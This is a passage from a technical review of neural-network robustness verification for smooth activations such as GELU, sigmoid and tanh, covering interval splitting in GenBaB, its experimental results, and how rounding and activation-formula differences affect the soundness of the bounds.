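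The 64 proofs for ELU, 33 for sigmoid and 21 for tanh come from networks with the same architecture. ELU is the most similar to ReLU, and its higher count fits the idea that stable neurons make verification easier. But the sigmoid and tanh networks came from an existing collection, whereas Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves. They also give no attack results for these three networks, so some of the unproven images may not be robust.

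Their convolutional networks allow a better comparison, because all six activations use the same architecture on each dataset and attack results are available. The table gives the number of proofs after tuning as a share of the images on which the attack failed.

| Activation | MNIST, change of 8/255 | CIFAR-10, change of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 75 of 92 (82%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| SiLU | 76 of 86 (88%) | 23 of 61 (38%) |
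| Mish | 66 of 92 (72%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| LiSHT | 86 of 95 (91%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| LogLog | 32 of 85 (38%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |
| AtanSq | 25 of 88 (28%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

LiSHT has the highest share on MNIST and the lowest on CIFAR-10, where LogLog has the highest. The order changes between datasets, so the activation alone does not seem to determine how tight the bounds are. But GELU, SiLU and Mish, which have similar shapes, are close together on both datasets.

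Training can easily affect the tightness of the bounds more than the choice of activation does. Salman and colleagues report results for two ReLU networks that had the same architecture and a permitted pixel change of 0.1, and differed only in their training. The attack found similar robust errors for them, 15.9% and 13.4%, but with two fixed lines the certified upper bound was 71.3% for one and 18.3% for the other.

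Smooth activations add a further complication, which is the scale of the pre-activations. Multiplying the weights before a ReLU by k and dividing those after it by k leaves the network's function and its relaxation unchanged. For GELU, the same change replaces GELU(z) by GELU(kz)/k, which bends more sharply as k grows and approaches ReLU. On [−r, r], the gap of this rescaled function is

(2Φ(kr) − 1)·r/2.

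With r = 1, it is 0.191 for k = 0.5, 0.341 for k = 1 and 0.499 for k = 3. Training settings that affect the size of the weights, such as weight decay, can therefore move a GELU network's bounds from the tight end of this range to the ReLU end.

A fair experiment would need several training runs per activation, with similar accuracy and resistance to attacks, and would need to report the widths of the pre-activation intervals and the share of stable ReLUs. Researchers could then use the gap formulas to predict which network has the tighter relaxations, and check the prediction against the proof counts.

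## What splitting an interval achieves

Tuning can only find the best lines for the intervals a verifier already has. If the resulting bounds are still too loose, the verifier can shorten the intervals. Branch-and-bound splits one neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p and bounds the output twice, once for [l, p] and once for [p, u]. Every input puts the neuron in one of these two parts, so proving the property for both parts proves it for every input. If the bound for one part is still too loose, the verifier splits that part again, at the same neuron or a different one. It stops when it has a proof for every part, when it finds a counterexample or when time runs out.

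For ReLU, the natural place to split is 0, because the function is linear on each side. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons, and that fixing one combination turns the network into a single affine map. The search must therefore end, though it can take very long. A curved activation has no linear pieces, so no split makes its relaxation exact.

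### The same proof with ReLU and GELU

Let x range over [−1, 1] and let y = f(x) − ½f(2x). For ReLU, y is 0 everywhere. For GELU, y = x·(Φ(x) − Φ(2x)), which is 0 at x = 0 and negative everywhere else. The property y ≤ 0 holds for both.

If the interval isn't split, the best upper bound on y is 0.5 for ReLU and 0.341 for GELU. Tuning the linear bounds can't improve either value, because at x = 0 the chord above f(x) has the same height as the bound, and any valid lower line for f(2x) is at most 0 there.

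Splitting the range of x at 0 also halves the interval of 2x. ReLU is linear on both halves, so the bound is 0 and the proof is complete. For GELU on [0, 1], the chord above f(x) is 0.841x. The tangent below GELU at 0.459 has the same slope, so x cancels and the bound is 0.038. The table shows the results as the verifier keeps halving the piece next to zero. By symmetry, the pieces to the left of zero give the same numbers.

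| Range of x | GELU's gap at the midpoint | Bound on y with ReLU | Bound on y with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.3413 | 0.5 | 0.3413 |
| [0, 1] | 0.0749 | 0 | 0.0377 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.0232 | 0 | 0.0116 |
| [0, 0.25] | 0.0061 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| [0, 0.125] | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0008 |

GELU's curvature is almost constant near zero, so each of the last halvings divides the gap by about four, consistent with the formula |f″|·(u − l)²/8. The output bound shrinks at the same rate but never reaches 0, because on [0, h] the chord Φ(h)·x lies above ½·GELU(2x) = x·Φ(2x) for 0 < x < h/2. So no finite number of splits can prove y ≤ 0.

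A property with some slack is much easier to prove. Five cuts prove y ≤ 0.01 and seven prove y ≤ 0.001, because the pieces away from zero need no further cuts. More generally, if the true maximum is strictly below the threshold, enough cuts will prove the property, provided that the bounds take every cut into account. However, that many cuts may take far longer than any time limit allows.

The fourfold gain from halving an interval depends on using sloped lines. Albarghouthi encloses sigmoid in rectangles between chosen points, for example from 0.5 to 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. Halving that interval replaces a rectangle of height 0.231 with two of heights 0.122 and 0.109, so the error only roughly halves. With a chord and a midpoint tangent as bounds, the gap falls from 0.0069 to 0.0009 in the left half and 0.0024 in the right.

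### Where to cut

The midpoint can be a poor place to split the interval of a curved activation. The next table gives the total area between the upper and lower lines for GELU on [−3, 1], using the least-area lines on each piece.

| Cut | Total area |
|---|---|
| None | 2.31 |
| −1, the midpoint | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.43 |
| About −0.27, the best point | 0.33 |

Splitting at the midpoint leaves all of [−1, 1], where GELU curves most, in one subinterval. For tanh on the same input interval, the midpoint is close to the best split point.

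Cutting at the inflection point doesn't always give the smallest total area. For tanh on [−1, 1], a cut at 0 reduces the area from 0.218 to 0.163, while a cut near 0.63 or −0.63 reduces it to 0.151. Even the best cut gains much less for tanh than a cut at 0 does for GELU on the same interval, where the area falls from 0.683 to 0.150, because tanh's lines were already close together before the cut.

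GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method by Shi and colleagues, chooses the cut point that minimises this total area. Before verification starts, it tries the possible cut points for every pair of limits between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, and stores the best one for each pair in a lookup table. The table covers about 500,000 pairs and takes up 4 MB. Building it took 49 seconds for the sigmoid model, 55 for tanh and 82 for GELU, and each table can be reused for any number of images.

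During verification, GenBaB finds the stored (l, u) pair closest to the actual interval and splits at the point stored for that pair. If that point lies outside the interval, it splits at the midpoint instead. An imprecise table entry can't make a proof wrong, since splitting at any point between l and u gives two parts that cover the interval. Like other area rules, the criterion used to choose the stored points ignores later layers.

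One number may also be an input to several nonlinear operations, as when SiLU is decomposed into a sigmoid and a product. GenBaB then adds up the areas for all of them. Cutting also helps a decomposed SiLU: on [−1, 1], a cut at 0 reduces the gap of the multiplication planes from 0.462 to about 0.12 on each half. With direct lines, the gap falls from 0.231 to 0.054, so the decomposed form still needs about one more round of cuts to match them.

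### Making the bound use the cut

Redrawing the lines after a split is not enough when the neuron is inside the network, because back-substitution ends with an evaluation over the whole input box, which still contains inputs from the other half. Suppose z ranges over [−1, 1], the verifier cuts at 0, and on the half with z ≥ 0 it uses the tangent to GELU at 0.5, 0.867z − 0.088, as the lower line. If z is the input x, the lower bound is 0.867·(−1) − 0.088 = −0.955, which is worse than the −0.5 from the line 0.5z before the cut.

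*Beta-CROWN* solves this with its multiplier β. On the half where z ≥ 0, the term −βz is zero or negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid:

GELU(z) ≥ (0.867 − β)·z − 0.088.

With β = 0.867, z cancels and the bound is −0.088. GenBaB uses the same technique with its own cut points in place of 0, and tunes the multipliers by gradient steps. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also translates the cut's restriction on z into a linear constraint on the network's input, and uses that constraint to shrink the input box and the intervals of selected neurons.

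### Which neuron to cut

Cutting k neurons once each can produce 2^k subproblems, so a verifier can afford to cut only a few neurons in a network with hundreds. Computing the true bound after every possible cut would take too long. GenBaB estimates it instead with a rule called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS):

1. It redraws the lines of the activations that the neuron feeds, once for each half.
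2. Using coefficients stored from the earlier back-substitution, it obtains an output bound of the form A·z + c, where z is the neuron's pre-activation.
3. It replaces z by a linear expression in the network's input. The verifier already has this expression, because it needed it to compute [l, u].
4. It evaluates the result over the input box.

Step 3 takes a shortcut by skipping all the layers between the neuron and the input. This works because GenBaB doesn't recompute the other neurons' intervals after a cut. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU, also stops early but discards the term with z, so it can't account for how z depends on the input. A poor estimate wastes time on an unhelpful cut, but the proof stays sound.

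### Results on MNIST

Shi and colleagues first tested GenBaB on eight existing MNIST networks, using the first 100 test images and a time limit of 300 seconds per image. In the network names, 6 × 100 means six layers of 100 neurons each. The last column again counts the images on which an attack failed.

| Network and pixel change | DeepPoly | CROWN | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | At most |
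|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100, 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200, 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100, 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional, 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100, 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200, 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100, 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional, 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

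Splitting raised the number of proofs from 553 to 585, and 181 images remain undecided. It added no proofs on two of the networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images are too loose for splitting to tighten them enough within the time limit, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust.

The two columns for fixed lines also add results to the earlier comparison of DeepPoly and CROWN. CROWN's lines proved more images than DeepPoly's on all four sigmoid networks, but DeepPoly's proved more on two of the four tanh networks.

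### Results on CIFAR-10

Shi and colleagues trained a second group of networks themselves, on CIFAR-10 images that an attack modified during training. They removed every image that plain CROWN could verify and every image on which an attack succeeded, then kept the first 100, so the counts below cover only hard cases. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255.

"Basic splitting" cuts at the midpoint and chooses neurons with a generalised BaBSR. The method in the next column uses BBPS instead of BaBSR, and the method in the last column uses both BBPS and the stored cut points.

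| Network | No splitting | Basic splitting | With BBPS | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
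| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

For sigmoid and tanh, almost all of the gain over basic splitting comes from choosing the right neuron. BBPS added 71 proofs on these six networks, and the stored cut points added four more. For GELU, basic splitting added 53 proofs, BBPS added 12 more and the cut points added another 17. This fits the areas on [−3, 1], where the midpoint was nearly the best cut for tanh but left more than twice the least possible area for GELU.

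Splitting helps less as networks grow. On four-layer GELU networks, it added 38 proofs with 100 neurons per layer and 12 with 500. Each split tightens the bounding lines of one neuron, which matters less when hundreds of other neurons also loosen the overall bounds.

Depth and size alone don't rule out a large gain, however. On a GELU version of a ResNet, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, GenBaB raised the number of verified instances from 24 to 74. Shi and colleagues had trained this network against changes of 2/255. They also tested the 4 × 100 networks with larger changes:

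| 4 × 100 network | 2/255, before and after splitting | 8/255, before and after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 33, 56 | 16, 37 |
| Tanh | 15, 26 | 11, 19 |
| GELU | 39, 65 | 34, 35 |

At 8/255, GELU gained one instance while the count for sigmoid more than doubled, so wider intervals alone don't explain the result. Shi and colleagues don't discuss it, and they don't report how many instances were left at this size after filtering, so 35 could be close to the total or far below it.

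Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two exactly linear pieces, so it can achieve much more than splitting a curved function. Four Vision Transformers with ReLU, which also contain products, quotients and exponentials, illustrate this. Across the four networks, α,β-CROWN proved 22 instances without splitting, 235 when it split only ReLUs and 242 when GenBaB let it split any operation. At most 300 instances were left to prove after an attack had removed those for which it found counterexamples.

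### Splitting smooth activations since GenBaB

Earlier splitting methods for smooth activations covered only S-shaped ones. VeriNet splits the intervals of sigmoid and tanh neurons but depends on a commercial linear-programming solver. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a verifier that instead searches for a counterexample in the relaxed network. If the real network doesn't fail on that input, the verifier refines the relaxation to exclude the counterexample. This refines the relaxation where the current proof attempt fails, whereas GenBaB estimates in advance where a split will help.

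Most recent work on branching concerns ReLU. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies how to choose the next neuron to split by examining the effects of possible splits, each of which separates a ReLU's active case from its inactive one. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes case splitting as typical for piecewise-linear neurons, but notes that it has also been used successfully on general activations.

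*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes an exception, CLIPPER, which was developed for control systems, where a network steers a machine whose new state becomes the network's next input. CLIPPER can cut the interval of any activation in the controller, always at the midpoint, and relies on the GenBaB paper for the soundness of these cuts. It can also cut the range of the machine's state at any time step. It compares the two kinds of cut using the gradient of the output bound at each place.

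CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances from a 2025 competition, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. Two of those tools accept only ReLU controllers, so they couldn't attempt seven of the instances. But the branching experiments compare splitting the machine's state with splitting the initial input, and don't isolate the effect of splitting activations. GenBaB's results suggest that splitting at the midpoint should lose little for sigmoid and tanh controllers but could lose more for GELU.

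Splitting can also be combined with better lines. Shi and colleagues note that their splitting method, GenBaB, doesn't depend on a particular relaxation, so a verifier could use it with the lines from SLiR. Kern and colleagues tested SLiR without splitting, and GenBaB's experiments didn't include SiLU. The MNIST network with SiLU would be a good first test, because tuning added no proofs there and left ten images undecided.

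## Whether the computed lines are really sound

The proof counts in the earlier sections assume that each computed line lies on the correct side of its curve. The arguments that it does used exact real numbers, exact tangent points and one fixed formula for each activation. A program rounds its numbers and stops its search for tangent points early, and the network it checks may use a slightly different formula for the activation.

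### The safe side of a tangent point

For tanh on [−1, 1], CROWN's upper line is tangent to the curve at 0.458. After four steps, the binary search has only narrowed this point to between 0.4375 and 0.5. Which of these two values is safe depends on whether the program draws the tangent at that value or a line with the same slope through the left endpoint of the graph.

| Value used | Tangent at this value | Line through the left endpoint with this slope |
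|---|---|---|
| 0.4375 (too small) | invalid, 0.021 below tanh at x = −1 | valid |
| 0.5 (too large) | valid | invalid, 0.044 below tanh at x = 0.5 |

The program should therefore keep both ends of the bracket and use the one that guarantees a valid line for its formula. The midpoint may give a valid line, but doesn't guarantee one.

After twenty steps, even using the wrong end of the search interval puts the tangent at most about 0.000001 below the curve. But back-substitution multiplies this error by the neuron's coefficient and adds up the errors of all neurons. With 500 neurons and coefficients of 1, the output bound could be wrong by 0.0005. Tuning increases the risk because gradient descent often pushes a tangent point to the end of its valid range, where the search error lies.

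The Python library boundlab avoids the search when bounding tanh. On intervals that cross zero, it draws a line through each endpoint with tanh's smallest slope on the interval. According to a comment in the source code, the result is sound but not the tightest possible. The method is labeled a CROWN relaxation in the comment, but on these intervals it is DeepPoly's construction.

### Tables of tangent points

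A tool can also compute the tangent points once and store them. The upper line's tangent point depends only on l, so a table for tanh might list 0.458 for l = −1 and 0.496 for l = −1.1.

Suppose a neuron has l = −1.04. The closest entry is for −1, but its tangent at 0.458 is 0.016 below tanh at x = −1.04. The entry for −1.1 is safe, because a line that is valid on an interval is also valid on any interval inside it. A tool must therefore round l down and u up, as Paulsen and Wang's precomputed templates do.

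Interpolating between table entries is not safe either. For tanh, with entries only at l = −1 and l = −2, linear interpolation puts the tangent point for l = −1.5 at 0.614, but the true value is 0.632. The resulting upper line is 0.030 below the curve at x = −1.5.

The errors can be much larger beyond the end of the table. If a table stops at l = −10 and a tool reuses the last entry for l = −12, the upper line equals −1.33 at the left end, although tanh never falls below −1. The tool needs a separate rule for such intervals, such as running the search again or using DeepPoly's endpoint slopes.

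### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. On [18, 20], sigmoid is within half that distance of 1, so a correctly rounded program computes both endpoint values as exactly 1. The chord between them is then the constant 1. The program uses this chord as a lower line, which is unsound because sigmoid is always below 1.

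The rounding error is tiny, but it grows with the size of the numbers. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a program calculates an intercept as f(u) − mu with u near 1,000, each rounding can move the line by about 0.00003.

A program can guard against rounding error by rounding upper intercepts up and lower intercepts down. It also has to compute each intercept from the rounded slope it stores. The additions and multiplications in back-substitution need the same outward rounding, even if the lines are exact.

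The network's own arithmetic is a separate problem. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in floating-point arithmetic, so the same network can give different outputs on different hardware. They cite earlier work showing that such differences can invalidate many safety proofs. The verifiers in VNN-COMP are supposed to analyze the network in exact arithmetic, so even a correct proof there does not guarantee that the property holds for the 32-bit program.

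### Two functions called GELU

Evaluating both formulas gives a maximum difference of about 0.00047 between exact GELU and its tanh approximation, near x = ±2.70, where the tanh version is higher. Near x = ±1.37, the exact function is higher by about 0.00023. At x = −2.70, the exact value is −0.0094 and the tanh value is −0.0089, so the difference is 5% of the function's value.

An upper line that touches exact GELU at 2.70 is 0.00047 too low there for a network that runs the tanh version. Raising every upper line by 0.00048 and lowering every lower line by 0.00024 would make the lines sound, once the verifier had proven that the tanh version never rises above or falls below exact GELU by more than these respective amounts. This would widen the gap between the lines by 0.2% on [−1, 1], but would make it more than ten times as large on [4, 6], where the original gap is only about 0.00006.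 It is better to draw the lines for the formula the network uses, and to compute the inflection points and minimum from that formula too.

Whether a network uses the exact GELU or its tanh approximation can depend on default settings. In ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, the GELU operation has an optional setting called "approximate". ROOT's *ParseGelu.cxx*, which reads these files for CERN's data-analysis software, defaults to "none" if the setting is missing. BrainPy's *gelu* function uses the tanh approximation by default, while its *GELU* layer uses the exact function. A test quoted in the forum thread *GELU Pytorch formula?* suggests that PyTorch uses the exact function.

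Paulsen and Wang define GELU by its tanh approximation, so LinSyn's solver proves its lines sound only for that version. LinSyn's margin of about 0.000001 is far too small to cover the difference between that version and exact GELU.

### Three ways to check a line

Methods that automatically generate lines include a soundness check, and a proof assistant can provide another. The two checks differ in how often they run and in what a user still has to trust.

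| Check | How often it runs | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proven shift after an unproven fit | once per activation or per layer | the optimiser's arithmetic and any constants supplied by hand |
| Solver call, as in LinSyn | for every new interval | the solver and the formula given to it |
| Machine-checked theorem | once per function | that the running code matches the theorem |

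A proven shift is the most practical choice for a verifier that tunes its lines, but it guarantees soundness only if its inputs are correct. SLiR's proof relies on an upper bound on the activation's slope. If a user entered 1 for GELU, which is the correct bound for ReLU, the lines might not be valid, because GELU's slope reaches 1.129.

A solver call is too slow for tuning, but it is a good way to test a hand-written rule during development.

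A machine-checked theorem gives the strongest guarantee, but only for the statement it proves. LeanDojo's Lean library, TorchLean, has no such theorem for its GELU rules, which use the tanh approximation. To find the function's range on an interval, a helper evaluates GELU at the endpoints and at one fixed estimate of the critical point. A documented caveat is that this helper is "not itself a proof".

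The warning is justified, because the documentation contains at least two mistakes. It places GELU's "small bump" near −1.5, but the minimum is near −0.75. If the helper used −1.5 as its fixed point, it would report a lower limit of −0.100 on [−3, 0] instead of −0.170. The documentation also swaps chords and tangents, using a tangent as the upper line where the function is convex and a chord where it is concave. On [−1, 1], the upper line would then be 0.5x, which is below the lower line, 0.5x + 0.341. A simpler version for other number types approximates GELU with ReLU, which is a valid upper bound but exceeds GELU by up to 0.170.

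Lean would reject a false theorem about any of these rules, but it can't catch unsound bounds in code that no theorem covers. LeanDojo's *Runtime CROWN operators* describes putting the code for fast execution in one file and the proofs in other modules. The short chord proof for x·g(x) would be a good first theorem to add.

### Checking activation functions in 32-bit arithmetic

Manino and colleagues tested whether general software verifiers, which analyse ordinary C programs, can handle neural-network code, including its rounding. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 small programs with known answers. Of these, 57 check properties of activation functions, including six for GELU and eight each for sigmoid and tanh. The properties include symmetry, monotonicity, limits on the slope and linear bounds such as tanh(x) ≤ 1. They established the correct answers by brute force over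 32-bit inputs and found that 44 of the 57 properties hold.

Rounding can make the computed values of an increasing function decrease. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), increases everywhere in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A verifier that takes the endpoint values as the function's range on this interval would get a lower limit above its upper limit.

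On average, the eight software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. These tools can't yet serve as an independent check on a neural-network verifier.

The study also gives some evidence on how often rounding changes a result. Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-COMP into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found in exact arithmetic. The counterexamples failed for only 2 of 208 properties. But the networks use ReLU, and this test can't show whether properties that verifiers had proven still hold in 32-bit arithmetic.

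The linear bounds in NeuroCodeBench apply to all inputs, so they don't test the lines that CROWN computes for a particular interval. The brute-force method could also test those lines. On [−1, 1], a program could compare a line with the activation at each of the roughly two billion 32-bit floating-point numbers. This would be too slow during verification but feasible for a sample of entries from a table.

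### Hidden counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) tests whole verifiers rather than individual lines. If a verifier reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute, nobody can tell whether it is correct. In VNN-COMP 2023, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a set of Vision Transformer problems, and the organisers found only later that the results were unsound.

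Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to make known mistakes. For each selected input, they chose a nearby point at random and trained the network to misclassify that point but resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. Any verifier that reports a proof for such an instance must contain an error. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

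The table shows the number of false proofs. Where two numbers appear, the first is for splitting activations and the second for splitting the input.

| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Sigmoid | 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| ReLU with average pooling | 20 | 10, 7 | 10, 4 | 0 |
| Vision Transformers with ReLU | 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 19 |
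| Other ReLU networks | 137 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced false proofs because both rely on auto_LiRPA, which treated the windows in an average-pooling layer as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed this. Marabou's false proofs for tanh were all on one of the two tanh networks. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version of Marabou and another verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims, but neither supports the Vision Transformers.

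These results suggest that the sigmoid and tanh lines in auto_LiRPA are sound, but they can't rule out small errors. Zhou and colleagues trained each network so that the wrong class wins by only about 0.01 at the hidden counterexample. A verifier would claim a false proof only if its bound were wrong by more than this margin, and usually the error would have to be larger still because the relaxation is loose, so a tangent point that is off by 0.000001 would go unnoticed.

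Later versions of the benchmark test smooth activations even less. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version with a simple ReLU network, and every instance in that version has a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) added a residual network, again with ReLU. No version, including the original, contains GELU or SiLU, whose lines need more cases and have had less testing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use their training method to build more test networks, and a GELU network would be a useful addition.
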